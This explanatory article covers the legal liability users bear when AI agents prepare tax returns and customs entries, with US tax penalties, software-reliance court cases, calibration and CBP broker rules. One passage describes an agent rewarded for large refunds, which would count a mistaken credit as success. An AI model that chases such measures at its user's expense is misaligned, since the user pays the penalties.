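# How an AI agent should act when its user is liable for errors in what it files

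## What it means for a user to answer for an agent's filing

AI agents now prepare tax returns, customs entries and other official forms. Such an agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps by reading documents, asking people questions and operating other software. When a form is wrong, the authority pursues the person or firm whose name is on it, not the program.

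Suppose a part-time student in the United States gives an agent a wage statement and some college receipts. The agent fills in a federal return and claims a credit for tuition. The student looks at the refund figure on the last screen and approves the return, and the agent submits it. Some months later, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) compares the return with the form on which the college reported the student's tuition and finds that they don't match. The IRS writes to the student, disallows the credit and asks for the money back.

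The IRS was making this comparison long before AI agents existed. GRF CPAs & Advisors' *Taxpayer Responsible for Inaccurate Return* recounts a dispute over the same kind of credit. The IRS sent the taxpayer a notice even though the taxpayer had never held the refund, all $1,853 of which had gone to pay a child-support debt.

The student in the example is the user, meaning the person or firm in whose name the agent files and who pays any tax, duty, interest or penalty. The user need not operate the agent. If an accountant runs it for a client, the client is still the user. The return in the example is a filing, meaning any return, entry or form that has legal effect once submitted to an authority.

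### What the user owes, and when care helps

The student owes the tax whatever caused the error, because the student never qualified for the credit. The IRS also charges interest on that tax from the original due date of the return, even if the student had an extension to file. It does not reduce interest for reasonable cause, the US tax defence that removes many penalties when the taxpayer made a sensible, good-faith effort to get the return right. It does reduce interest if the underlying tax or penalty is reduced, or if an IRS employee caused an unreasonable error or delay. Otherwise, an error found after two years carries two years of interest, however carefully the student and the agent worked. An importer who declares too little customs duty likewise owes the shortfall, whether or not the importer was at fault.

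Penalties are different, because some of them depend on what the user did or knew. They fall into three kinds:

- Strict liability, which holds whatever care the user took and whatever the user knew. Example: a taxpayer claims a tax benefit from a deal that lacks economic substance (roughly, one that changes little for the taxpayer except the tax), and no amount of good faith lifts the penalty.
- Liability that care excuses. Example: a taxpayer understates income by a large amount, but escapes the penalty by showing reasonable cause.
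- Liability that depends on knowledge. Example: a taxpayer commits a crime by wilfully signing a return that he or she does not believe to be true.

A section of the U.S. Code (2021) sets out the reasonable-cause defence in one paragraph and withdraws it in the next for transactions without economic substance. The defence covers only the portion of an underpayment for which the taxpayer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, so careful work on a tuition credit does not excuse a careless entry elsewhere on the return.

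What the agent should do depends on the kind of liability. Under strict liability, only a correct entry, or no entry, protects the user. If the law excuses users who took care, a record of what the agent checked and what the user told it may also help the user after an error is found. If liability depends on what the user knew, the agent's messages become evidence. A user who signed after the agent warned that a deduction was probably false will struggle to claim they honestly believed in it.

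### Who bears the cost of a wrong entry

Taxpayers keep final responsibility for their returns even when they hire help. According to the IRS's *Topic no. 254, How to choose a tax return preparer*, a paid preparer is "primarily responsible" for the overall accuracy of a return, while the taxpayer is "ultimately accountable" for every item on it. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS, applied the same rule to AI when it warned people not to rely solely on tax advice from chatbots. In CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?*, Julie Siegel, a former deputy chief of staff at the US Treasury, said that if Claude, Anthropic's AI model, misreads a form and the user ends up owing a lot of money, the user is left "holding the bag".

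So far the agent's user is in the same position as an accountant's client. The difference is that a paid human preparer also has something to lose. The preparer must sign the return and add an identification number. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Tax Return Preparer Penalties* (2024) lists conduct for which preparers can be personally penalized, including failing to sign and unreasonably or recklessly understating the client's tax. Attorneys, accountants and other practitioners must also follow Circular 230, the federal rules on practice before the IRS, and can lose the right to practise if they break them. A preparer who is tempted to please a client by claiming a doubtful credit therefore has a personal reason not to.

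An agent chooses entries just as a preparer does, but it has no money, signature or licence to lose, and its maker may not accept responsibility either. *Can AI Do Your Taxes?*, from the trade publication PYMNTS, describes a trial of a tax agent from the AI company Perplexity. It notes that the agent cannot take legal responsibility for errors and that Perplexity offers the output for reference only. The agent calculated a balance $66 lower than the one on a human-prepared return, and PYMNTS did not establish which figure was right. Most users would welcome the lower figure and, if it was wrong, would find out only if the IRS wrote to them.

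When one party makes the choices and another pays for the mistakes, economists call it moral hazard. The comparison is imperfect because an agent has no money of its own to protect and no desire to gamble with anyone else's. Its behavior depends on what its developers trained it to do and how they measure success. A developer who looks at completed returns, large refunds and customer satisfaction in April will record the student's mistaken credit as a success on all three measures. The developer also has a reputation to protect, but learns about the errors months later, one user at a time.

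The gap is narrower when a professional runs the agent. In June 2026 the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility, which enforces Circular 230, issued an alert on generative AI (Bramwell, 2026, *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals*). The office expects firms, among other things, to exercise due diligence on AI outputs (Gaetano, 2026, *IRS rolls out AI guidelines for tax pros*). Unlike a taxpayer who uses an agent at home, a client whose accountant uses one therefore still has a professional between the agent and the IRS whose licence is at stake.

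### What the agent can do when it is unsure

Suppose the student's receipts do not show whether a scholarship covered part of the tuition. The agent can submit the return on its best guess, ask the student, refer the question or the whole return to a qualified human, or decline to submit and hand back a draft with the reason it stopped. The last three are forms of deference, in which the agent leaves the decision to the user.

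Deferring to the user or a professional has drawbacks too. Questions take time, professionals charge fees, and failing to submit a return can itself lead to a penalty. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Why do I owe a penalty and interest* lists failure to file first among the common penalties. Asking also achieves little if the agent will do the same thing whatever the answer. In the PYMNTS trial, the agent asked for a Social Security number, the testers refused to give one, and the agent finished the return anyway. This did little harm because the return was a draft, but if the missing fact had been the scholarship, the agent would have had to guess to continue.

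To choose well among these moves, the agent needs a usable measure of its own doubt. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent puts 90% confidence on each of 1,000 entries and 900 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 700 are correct, it is overconfident, and a user who trusted the 90% figure has accepted three times the risk of error that the figure implied. Abstention is when the agent gives no answer or takes no action because it is not sure enough.

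Calibration and abstention work together. Suppose an agent has 100 entries to fill in, and is 99% sure of 80 and 70% sure of the other 20. If it is well calibrated and fills in everything, it will make about 6.8 errors, 0.8 in the first group and 6 in the second. If it abstains on the 20 doubtful entries and asks the user about them, the expected errors among the entries it fills in alone drop to 0.8, but the user has 20 questions to answer. If the agent is poorly calibrated, and the entries it marks 99% are right only 90% of the time, it asks the same 20 questions but makes about 8 errors in the entries it didn't ask about.

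Calibration is not sufficient either. An agent that assigned 93% confidence to each of the original 100 entries would be almost perfectly calibrated, since about 93 of them are right, but it could not tell which 20 to ask the user about.

### Advising, preparing and submitting

People use "AI for taxes" to mean three different things. The simplest is a chatbot that gives advice, such as explaining a rule or estimating a refund, while the user makes the entries somewhere else. The TurboTax apps inside Claude and ChatGPT are close to this. According to TurboTax (2026), they give estimates and document checklists in the chat, and the user then goes to TurboTax itself to file.

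The second is filing software, which prepares the return by fixed rules and, with the authority's permission, transmits it electronically. The IRS named eight such products as partners in its Free File programme for 2026. Ben Borodach, founder of the filing company april, told Money (2026) that language models are "probabilistic" and may answer the same question differently each time, whereas april's tax engine is deterministic, so the same facts always give the same result. But fixed rules guarantee only the calculation. The student's tuition figure could still be the wrong one to enter.

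The third is an agent that operates such software for the user and supplies those facts. TaxGPT sells one to accountants. According to Accounting Today's *TaxGPT AI agent aims to complete the whole tax return*, it opens the accountant's own tax program in a browser, types in the data, runs the program's checks and flags anything that needs human judgment. A second agent then compares the return with the source documents. The accountant resolves the flagged items and must make the final submission personally. Perplexity's agent is for taxpayers themselves. According to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Launches AI Agent That Drafts Tax Returns*, it reviews their files, asks about their finances and drafts the return on official forms. It does not file the return.

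An AI model needs no authorisation of its own to file electronically if it can use the website of an authorised company. This weakens the barrier that Bill Harris, a former chief executive of TurboTax, described to Money in February 2026, when he said that AI models cannot complete the step of electronic filing. Thinking and Feeling Out Loud's *The Last Human Hand* describes Claude navigating an e-filing site in this way while the writer kept the decisions. An agent that can fill in every box on a page can generally submit it too. Where a human still does that step, it is largely because the maker or the user chose that arrangement, and either could change it.

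An agent that fills in a form can put an error there directly, whereas bad advice reaches the form only if the user enters it. Only the user's review can catch the agent's errors, and they have legal effect once the agent submits the form.

### How many people used AI in the 2026 season

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Survey of U.S. Taxpayers Who Have Filed* (2026), which covered 1,200 people in late March, has the best figure for actual use. It found that 19% had used AI to help prepare their return, 11% for the first time. The most common purposes were answering questions about tax rules, choosing deductions and reviewing a return for errors, so most of this use was advice. Among people with income from tips or overtime, 39% had used AI, compared with 9% of everyone else. Congress had just changed the rules for that income, so it is a likely area for a model to repeat out-of-date law.

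Other surveys counted other things:

- IPX1031's *Tax Procrastination Statistics 2026* (2026), from a property-exchange company that questioned 1,005 people in January, found that 21% planned to use AI to help them file.
- Qlik's *Mid-Career Americans Emerge as AI-Power Users During the 2026 Tax Season* (2026) drew on 2,001 people whom the polling firm Censuswide surveyed in February. Among those required to file, 11% had used AI tools for tax help or planned to.
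- Adobe's *The new tax assistant* (2026) put "adoption" at 26%, up from 11% a year earlier, among 1,010 full-time workers.

Adobe describes its figure sometimes as people using AI and sometimes as people planning to, and about 40% of its sample were entrepreneurs and freelancers, yet CBS News reported it as the share of people now using AI to file. OpenAI's own data show that tax-related searches on ChatGPT quadrupled between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, according to Government Technology's *How often did Americans turn to AI for help with their taxes* (2026), but don't give a share of taxpayers.

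None of these surveys separated returns that an agent filled in or submitted from those where a chatbot only answered a question, so the number of users who signed for entries an agent had chosen is unknown.

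## Establish which tax penalties apply and what excuses them

US federal tax penalties differ in size and in what excuses them, so an agent that is unsure of an entry needs to know which one a mistake would bring. The main ones for individuals and small firms are these:

| What goes wrong | Penalty | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, or a substantial understatement of income tax | 20% of the resulting underpayment | Reasonable cause and good faith |
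| A tax benefit from a transaction without economic substance | 20% of the resulting underpayment, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts | No amount of care |
| A late return | 5% of the unpaid tax per month, up to 25% | Reasonable cause, without wilful neglect |
| A late or missing Form 3520, for large gifts from abroad | 5% of the gift per month, up to 25% | Reasonable cause, without wilful neglect |
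| A missing Form 8300, for cash payments over $10,000 to a business | $250 per form, adjusted for inflation, and the same again for not giving the payer a statement | Reasonable cause, without wilful neglect |

### The accuracy penalty

Section 6662 of the Internal Revenue Code, the main US tax statute, sets a 20% penalty. One ground for it is negligence, which means failing to make a reasonable attempt to comply with the tax law or to keep adequate records. Another is a substantial understatement of income tax, which depends only on the size of the understatement. According to The Tax Adviser's *Penalties under codified economic substance doctrine upheld*, an understatement is substantial if it exceeds the greater of $5,000 or 10% of the tax the return should have shown.

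Suppose a freelancer's return should show tax of $30,000 and the agent's version shows $24,000. The $6,000 gap is more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the correct tax, so the penalty is $1,200 unless the freelancer has an excuse. If the correct tax were $80,000, the threshold would be $8,000, and the IRS would need another ground, such as negligence, to penalize the same gap. The student with the mistaken tuition credit is in that position too. A wrong credit of $2,000 falls below the threshold and costs a further $400 only if the student was negligent. (Strong legal support for an entry, or disclosure of it to the IRS, can also reduce an understatement.)

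The IRS can impose this penalty with very little human involvement. In Clark, a case covered in Journal of Accountancy's *IRS did not concede taxpayer's self-employment tax liability*, the agency's automated underreporter program calculated the penalty. The Tax Court held that a penalty calculated this way does not need a supervisor's written approval. The IRS only had to show that the understatement was large enough, and Clark then had to prove that the penalty was wrong.

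Taxpayers usually get the penalty excused through the reasonable-cause defence in section 6664(c). The IRS and the courts apply it case by case and consider the taxpayer's experience, knowledge and education. Under the Treasury's regulation, the most important factor is generally how much effort the taxpayer made to work out the correct tax, so an honest belief that the return was right is not enough by itself.

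Effort doesn't excuse a penalty if a transaction lacks economic substance, because liability is then strict. A transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's position apart from federal income tax and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it other than that tax. Sunil Patel, a Texas doctor, insured his businesses with companies he controlled. He paid them far more than he paid commercial insurers, often for the same risks, and deducted the premiums. In 2025 the Tax Court found the arrangement failed both tests, and it upheld a 40% penalty for two of the years because Patel had not disclosed the relevant facts. The court upheld 40% penalties for a similar arrangement in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *U.S. Tax Court Sustains 40 Percent Accuracy-Related Penalties in Microcaptive Insurance Case* (2026).

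For individuals, the economic-substance test covers only transactions connected with a business or with producing income, so an employee with one wage statement is unlikely to encounter it, though a business owner might. If a user has deducted large insurance premiums paid to a company they control, the agent should refer the deduction to a professional before claiming it.

### Late returns and missing forms

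The late-filing penalty in section 6651 is 5% of the unpaid tax for each month or part of a month, up to 25%. The separate late-payment penalty is 0.5% a month, but the combined rate stays at 5% while both apply. A user who owes $4,000 and files and pays six weeks late owes $400 in penalties, because the partial second month counts as a full one. A user who is due a refund normally owes no late-filing penalty, because there is no unpaid tax. Whether an agent costs its user money by holding back a return over one doubtful entry can therefore depend on whether the user owes tax and has an extension.

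A missing information form can cost much more than a wrong figure, even when the user owes no tax. In *Zhang v. Internal Revenue Service* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Jinming Zhang had received $287,108 in wedding gifts from her family in China. She filed her 2017 return on time with TurboTax, but without Form 3520, which she didn't know about. She learned of it in 2018 and filed it that October. The IRS charged her the maximum penalty, 25% of the gifts, or $71,777, and later reduced it by a fifth on appeal.

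A developer who measures only the accuracy of completed entries would miss this kind of error. Every figure on the return could be right, and the agent could be justifiably sure of each, even though no one asked whether the user had received money from abroad.

### Whether reliance on software excuses the user

Taxpayers who rely on a competent professional can often avoid the accuracy penalty. Under the Tax Court's three-part test in *Neonatology Associates* (2000), the adviser must have had enough expertise to justify reliance, the taxpayer must have supplied the necessary and accurate information, and the taxpayer must have actually relied on the adviser's judgment in good faith. Federal Tax Procedure (2026) describes a recent case in which the Georges claimed research credits on the advice of alliantgroup, a major provider of such advice, and the Tax Court found that they had reasonable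 cause.

Relying on someone else does not excuse a missed deadline so easily. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), an executor left an estate tax return to a lawyer, who filed it about three months late. The Supreme Court upheld the penalty, reasoning that taxpayers may rely on a professional for advice about tax law but need no special training to know that a return has a deadline and to make sure it is met. In *Spottiswood* (2018), a federal court in California applied the same standard to a couple who tried to file through TurboTax and didn't notice that the IRS had rejected their return. An agent that submits a return should therefore check that the IRS has accepted it, and alert the user if it hasn't.

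For wrong entries, the courts have mostly asked who made the mistake. The Tax Court wrote in *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), "Tax preparation software is only as good as the information one inputs into ..." Judges have quoted that line ever since, including in *Lam v. Commissioner*, which TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court Rejects “Geithner Defense,” Says Reliance on TurboTax Does Not Excuse* (2010) excerpts. Ms. Lam had used TurboTax to deduct losses on a rental property where her father lived rent free, and had treated trading losses as ordinary business losses. She compared herself to Timothy Geithner, then Treasury Secretary, who had also blamed TurboTax for mistakes. The court accepted that she had acted in good faith, but upheld the penalty because she and her husband had not been prudent enough to consult a professional or the IRS website.

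Robert and Ronda Morales also lost, although their mistake was easier to make. Each used TurboTax to claim an $8,000 credit for first-time homebuyers, which was open only to people who had not owned a main home in the previous three years. They had sold their old home about six weeks too late to qualify. In *Morales v. Comm'r*, Judge Kroupa (2012) upheld a penalty of $1,600 against each of them. She found that they had probably made an honest mistake, but they could not show that the software was at fault because they had not put TurboTax's instructions or their own answers in evidence. In a footnote, she left open whether reliance on software would be a defence if a taxpayer could prove a programming flaw or an error in the instructions. *Taxpayer cannot blame software* (Smalley, 2017) reports that the Tax Court rejected another attempt to blame software in 2017.

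The exception is *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011). The taxpayer had bought a more advanced version of his usual software to handle an unfamiliar form, then left out an item of income while entering the data. The Tax Court excused him because it was an isolated slip by someone who had tried to get the return right. *Olsen* is weak support for a user who did little and trusted the software to do the rest, because it excused the taxpayer's own slip rather than a fault in the program, and because it is a summary opinion, which the Tax Court does not treat as precedent. Mock and Shurtz's *The TurboTax Defense* argues that the courts have missed a chance to clarify when reliance on software is justified, and that the Treasury should issue detailed rules.

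#### When the software misses a required form

More recent disputes concern software that failed to alert the taxpayer to a form. Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest, a car auction business, had to file Form 8300 for customers who paid more than $10,000 in cash. After the IRS penalized it for missing forms in 2014, it bought a program that could track cash payments and print the forms. It filed 116 forms for 2016, but the IRS found that it should have filed at least 266 more. The penalties came to $118,140, according to Journal of Accountancy's *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information-reporting failures*.

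The business lost in the Tax Court in April 2025, but the court's reasoning leaves some room for other users. As Current Federal Tax Developments' *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest LLC v. Commissioner* recounts, the court accepted that a software malfunction could excuse a filer who had used the software correctly. It also held that *Boyle* does not rule out the defence when someone has been misadvised about the need to file. Dealers Auto's defence failed because the company could not show what had gone wrong or that its staff had entered the data correctly, and it had no adequate controls to catch missing forms. The court thought the drop from at least 212 forms in 2014 to 116 in 2016 should have alerted the company. An agent could easily make that comparison each year and ask the user to explain a large change.

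Jiaxing Huang has a stronger case. Her parents, who lived abroad, gave her money in 2015 and 2016 to help her settle in the United States and buy a house. TurboTax's guidance was that gift recipients report nothing, however large the gift, which omits the rule for foreign gifts. Huang learned about Form 3520 in April 2018 and promptly filed it for both years. The IRS automatically assessed penalties of about $91,000, mistakenly raised them to more than $153,000, and eventually cut them to $36,495.50. She paid and sued for a refund.

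In *Huang v. United States of America* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss Huang's reasonable-cause claim. He pointed to the TurboTax guidance, her prompt correction, her inexperience and the complexity of the rule, and cited *Olsen*, where good-faith reliance on software had helped. But at this stage he had to accept her allegations as true and decide only whether they made a plausible claim. The IRS had objected that she did not say whether she had entered complete data about the gifts, and that she had not consulted a professional, and she may still lose on either point. No later ruling appears to have settled the claim, and Bloomberg Tax's *IRS’s Penalty Policy for Foreign Gifts Discourages Compliance* notes that it remains undecided whether information from TurboTax can count as advice.

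Zhang's case has resolved even less. The IRS conceded that her reasonable-cause claim should go forward and asked the court to dismiss only other claims, such as her argument that the penalty was an excessive fine. In May 2026 the court dismissed those claims and sent the reasonable-cause claim to discovery, in which the two sides exchange evidence. Zhang had studied for a master's degree in accounting and returned to the United States in 2014 to take the accountants' licensing exam. That background may count against her, since courts consider a taxpayer's education and experience.

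The IRS has changed its procedure since it penalized the two women. In late 2024 it announced that it would read a taxpayer's explanation before assessing a penalty for a late Form 3520, according to Mondaq's *Failure to File IRS Form 3520*.

#### Generative AI

No court appears to have decided whether relying on a generative AI system for the return itself can be reasonable cause. Wood (2026) notes in *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause—Not For AI Tax Research* that the Taxpayer Advocate Service considers relying on AI advice without checking it with a tax professional unlikely to count as reasonable. A court could disagree, but a user would be unwise to count on it.

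The Tax Court's recent decisions about AI mostly concern papers filed in court. *A recipe for sanctions*, in the Journal of Accountancy, discusses *Clinco*, which involved invented legal authorities. *Tax Court Navigates AI Misuse Rules for Self-Represented Filers*, from Bloomberg Government, reports that a judge in *Khoja* questioned an IRS lawyer about the apparent use of AI in a motion. These cases concern people's duties to a court when they cite the law, and don't settle whether a taxpayer acted reasonably in trusting an agent with a return.

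### How an agent can weaken or support the user's defence

If the taxpayer's effort matters most, an agent that does all the work may leave its user with a poor defence. Suppose the student gives the agent access to a bank account and the college's website, and gets back a refund figure and a button to approve it. Unlike Ms. Lam, who filled in her own forms, the student has made no effort to work out the tax and can point only to having chosen the agent.

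In Wood's example, a taxpayer earned $300,000, but the Form 1099, on which a payer reports what it paid, shows a smaller amount. The taxpayer may reasonably have copied the figure without noticing the error if the form shows $285,000, but that is much harder to believe if it shows $300. A person who sees the $300 figure will probably question it, but they can't if an agent copies it into the return without showing it to them. A very large refund raises a similar problem. Under the regulations, failing to check a deduction or credit that seems "too good to be true" is a strong sign of negligence, and the Tax Court used this against Patel.

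A court might still excuse a user who did very little. Freeman Law summarizes a case in which Mr. Janangelo owed fraud penalties for four years of joint returns, while his wife escaped the accuracy penalties because she had reasonably relied on him to prepare the returns. So the person relied on does not always have to be a professional. But Mrs. Janangelo relied on her husband, and her case is weak support for excusing a user who relied on a program, particularly since the Tax Court has held that tax software is not professional advice.

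The older software cases don't fit agents neatly either. Ms. Lam and the Moraleses entered their own information, whereas an agent may read the documents and decide what to enter. Its user could argue that a wrong entry was a flaw in the product, a question Kroupa left open. The IRS could reply that the user chose the tool and approved the result. The user's argument looks better if they gave complete and accurate information, but nobody can yet say which side would win.

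Either way, the user will need evidence of what happened. That evidence is harder to get from an agent than from conventional software, because a language model may respond differently when run again. For each entry that required judgment, the agent should save the document it used, the question it asked, the user's answer and the model version, and give the user a copy. Firms especially need these records. When the IRS penalizes an individual, it must first produce evidence that the penalty applies, but Dealers Auto, as a company, did not have that protection.

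Under the regulation, though, the effort that matters is the taxpayer's, and the agent's records show the agent's own. The agent should therefore leave the user some real work to do. It could show the student the tuition and scholarship figures side by side and ask whether they match the college's records, rather than ask for approval of the refund alone. It need not do this for every box. It should prioritize facts that the user knows better than the agent and that would change the tax or require another form.

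### What the IRS expects of professionals who use AI

Professionals have clearer instructions. On June 24, 2026, the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility issued an alert that applies the existing duties in Circular 230 to generative AI. Practitioners must verify the facts, citations and calculations that AI produces, and treat its output as a starting point, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*. The office says final decisions "must always rest with qualified professionals".

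Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* goes through the alert rule by rule. Practitioners must understand how their AI tools work and where they fail. The people who run a firm must have procedures for training staff, protecting client data, monitoring accuracy and vetting outside tools. It may be unreasonable for practitioners giving written advice to rely on a system whose reasoning they can't examine. They should also pass savings from AI on to clients, and may break the rules on fees if they bill for hours they didn't work.

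The alert covers practitioners, so it puts no new duty on a person who uses an agent at home. When a developer sells an agent to accounting firms, the accountant must be able to trace each figure to a document and a calculation, and must have enough time to check them. An accountant who approves the agent's return without checking it has not met the standard. If the accountant does check it, the client is in a better position than the home user, because the client can claim to have relied on a professional's judgment, as the Georges did.

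### The UK rule on careless inaccuracies

In the United Kingdom, under Schedule 24 to the Finance Act 2007, a taxpayer who understates tax owes no penalty if he or she took reasonable care. If the taxpayer was careless, the penalty is up to 30% of the tax at stake, and HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, can reduce it to nothing if the taxpayer reports the error unprompted. Deliberate errors carry higher penalties. The Act also covers mistakes by someone acting for the taxpayer, and protects a taxpayer who satisfies HMRC that he or she took reasonable care to avoid them. That provision predates AI agents, and it is uncertain whether a program would count as an agent under it. But a British user, like an American one, would need to show some care of his or her own. A taxpayer who discovers an innocent error in a submitted return and takes no reasonable steps to tell HMRC is treated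 as having been careless. An AI agent that finds a mistake in last year's return while preparing this year's should therefore tell the user at once.

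## Establish the liability for customs entries and other regulatory forms

US customs law is stricter about a user's errors than tax law is. An importer must use reasonable care when declaring goods to U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP). If CBP shows that the declaration was wrong, the importer usually has to prove that it used reasonable care.

Under section 1484 of *Title 19* of the U.S. Code, the importer declares the goods' value, tariff code and rate of duty in a filing called an entry. Crowell's *Customs 101* adds the country of origin and whether the goods may legally be imported. Duty is usually a percentage of the value, and the code and origin determine the percentage, so a mistake in any of the three can change the duty owed.

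The codes come from the Harmonized Tariff Schedule of the United States. Most trading countries share the first six digits of a code. The United States adds two digits that set the duty rate and two more for statistics.

Some goods need a second code for an additional duty. In a case before the U.S. Court of International Trade, CBP had classified Cyber Power's goods under an ordinary code and a second code for certain Chinese products. The second code added a duty of 10%, which rose to 25% in May 2019. Cyber Power argued that different additional codes applied. At the 25% rate, an agent that chose the correct ordinary code but omitted the additional one could leave its user owing $25,000 on a $100,000 shipment.

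### Penalties for a wrong entry

Section 1592 of the same title penalizes importers who bring in goods by means of a material false statement or omission that results from negligence, gross negligence or fraud. An error is material if it could influence a CBP decision, for example about duty or whether to admit the goods.

The penalty guidelines on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, define the three levels. An importer is negligent if it fails to use the care and competence expected of someone in its position. Gross negligence requires actual knowledge or wanton disregard of the relevant facts, together with indifference to legal duties. Fraud requires a knowing falsehood.

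Suppose an agent enters goods with a dutiable value of $100,000 under a code that carries 5% duty, when the correct code carries 15%. The importer pays $5,000 instead of $15,000. The goods have a domestic value, roughly what they would sell for in the United States, of $130,000.

| Level | Maximum penalty | In this example | What each side must prove in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Twice the unpaid duty | $20,000 | The government proves the false statement or omission; the importer proves it was not negligent |
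| Gross negligence | Four times the unpaid duty | $40,000 | The government proves every element |
| Fraud | The domestic value of the goods | $130,000 | The government proves fraud by clear and convincing evidence |

The importer owes the missing $10,000 on top of any penalty. The first two penalties also can't exceed the goods' domestic value, which matters for cheap goods with a high duty.

CBP often settles for less than the maximum. The *Guidelines for the Imposition and Mitigation of Penalties* in the 2012 Code of Federal Regulations set the usual range at 0.5 to 2 times the lost duty for negligence ($5,000 to $20,000 in this example), 2.5 to 4 times for gross negligence, and 5 to 8 times for fraud. Inexperience and a good record could reduce a penalty for negligence. An importer that reports its own error before it knows of an investigation pays much less.

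An error can lead to a large penalty even if it doesn't change the duty owed. If the agent had declared the wrong country of origin but the duty was the same, the maximum penalty on this shipment would again be $20,000 for negligence (20% of the dutiable value) and $40,000 for gross negligence (40%). An agent that asks only about entries that change the duty would miss this risk.

### Why negligence comes close to strict liability

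In most negligence cases, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant was careless, but under Section 1592 the importer must prove that it exercised reasonable care. To put that burden on the importer, the government need only show a materially false statement or omission, according to a 2006 appeals court decision against Ford that Judge Eaton (2026) quoted in *United States v. Franco Tire Distribution, Inc*.

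Franco imported two shipments of truck and bus tires from China in 2019. Its entries left out the case numbers that would have shown CBP that two trade orders imposed extra duties of 2.83% and 42.16% on the tires. After CBP noticed, Franco corrected the entries and paid the $27,941.49 it owed. CBP still demanded a penalty of twice that amount, because paying the duty does not reduce the figure it bases the penalty on.

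Franco told CBP that it was new to the industry and that tariffs on China had been changing quickly. CBP halved the penalty but restored the full amount when Franco didn't pay. Franco did not defend the lawsuit that followed, so it never tried to prove reasonable care. In June 2026 the court ordered it to pay $55,882.98 plus interest.

A court can set a penalty below the maximum even when the importer does not appear. The government sought a default judgment against another tire company, Rago Tires, for $56,435.48 for gross negligence or $28,217.74 for negligence (Laroski, 2025). The court weighed 14 factors and set the penalty at $14,108.87, the amount of duty Rago should have paid, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Court Nixes Bid for Tougher Penalty on Entry Error*. The court saw signs of confusion or neglect over a brief period by a "relatively unsophisticated importer".

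An importer that proves reasonable care owes no penalty, so this is still not strict liability. The government can also lose if its claim lacks detail. Willson International's *Court of International Trade Denies Penalty Case against Out of Business Importer* describes a company that had reported misclassified medical scrubs and paid more than $800,000 in duty. The court refused to add a $51,102 negligence penalty because the government had not given enough detail to support its claim that the company failed to use reasonable care.

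In *United States v. Wanxiang Am. Corp* (2023), the U.S. Court of International Trade held that the government can plead a false statement by alleging only a misclassification. It also held that even a non-binding notice from U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can support a finding of gross negligence. An agent therefore needs access to the importer's correspondence with CBP. Otherwise it may keep using a tariff code that CBP has already questioned.

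#### Errors that an agent repeats

Clerical errors and mistakes of fact do not violate section 1592 unless they are part of a pattern of negligent conduct. The guidelines limit clerical errors to mistakes in arithmetic or transcription, so the exception could cover an agent that copies $12,500 as $15,200, but would not normally cover one that identifies a product correctly but picks the wrong code. A mistake of fact is a genuine but wrong belief about the facts, and it excuses the importer only if the belief did not result from negligence. An importer that had good reason to trust its supplier's description of a fabric has a better claim than one whose agent ignored a laboratory report that contradicted it.

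Under a rule in the statute that predates AI agents, an electronic system's unintentional repetition of an initial clerical error is not by itself a pattern of negligence. The eCFR guidelines limit this rule. Failing to correct the error after CBP has pointed it out could be a violation, and repeating a clerical mistake over a long time or across many entries could indicate such a pattern.

It is unclear how the rule applies to a language model. Conventional software that copies a wrong figure from a saved template is plainly repeating one error, but a model that reads each invoice separately and misreads them all the same way may be making a new error each time. A developer should not rely on the exception, and should have the agent compare new entries with past ones so that when one is corrected, it checks the others.

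### What CBP allows an unlicensed AI service to do

Importers often hire a customs broker to prepare their entries. Under the U.S. Code's *Customs brokers* section, only a licensed broker may conduct "customs business" for someone else. The term covers preparing any document, or part of one, intended for CBP, even if another person signs and files it. It does not cover merely transmitting data that someone else supplied for that purpose. Anyone who intentionally breaks the rule faces a penalty of up to $10,000 per transaction.

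On January 16, 2026, CBP applied this definition to an AI service in ruling HQ H350722. A foreign company without a licence ran an online platform that served importers for a fee. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms* sets out CBP's view of each service:

| Service | Customs business? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting importers with licensed brokers | No | The company did not help decide what information went to the broker for the entry, or send it to CBP |
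| Reading shipping documents and pre-filling entry data | Yes | Preparing any part of a document for CBP counts |
| Suggesting tariff codes to six digits | No | This is general information, separate from any particular import |
| Suggesting codes to eight or ten digits for customers using a broker on the platform | Yes | It directs importers and brokers how to prepare the entry |
| Certifying and submitting Form 5106, which registers an importer's identity | Yes | The form is prepared for CBP to allow an entry |

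The second row matters most for agents, since most of their work is reading documents and filling in forms. *Even AI Needs a License* (Diaz and Pirson, 2026) quotes CBP's position that "an unlicensed entity cannot decide what data should appear on an entry", whether it extracts the data by hand or by software. The platform would have broken the rule even if another company had built the document reader. The rule also applies even if no one files the entry, according to *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI* (Finn, 2026).

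The seventh and eighth digits of a tariff code set the US duty rate. An unlicensed service can therefore narrow the code for a shipment to six digits, but must leave the digits that determine the duty to the importer or a broker.

Lawyers and forwarders disagree about disclaimers. Finn reads the ruling as allowing a classification tool that gives only general guidance, is separate from broker services and carries a meaningful disclaimer. Green Worldwide's *CBP Defines Limits of Unlicensed Digital Platforms in Ruling HQ H350722* (2026) concludes that a disclaimer changes nothing if the tool gives ten-digit codes for goods that someone is importing or intends to import. Both can be right if a disclaimer helps show that a tool gives only general guidance but makes no difference for one that prepares an entry. A developer would be safer limiting what the tool does than adding a disclaimer.

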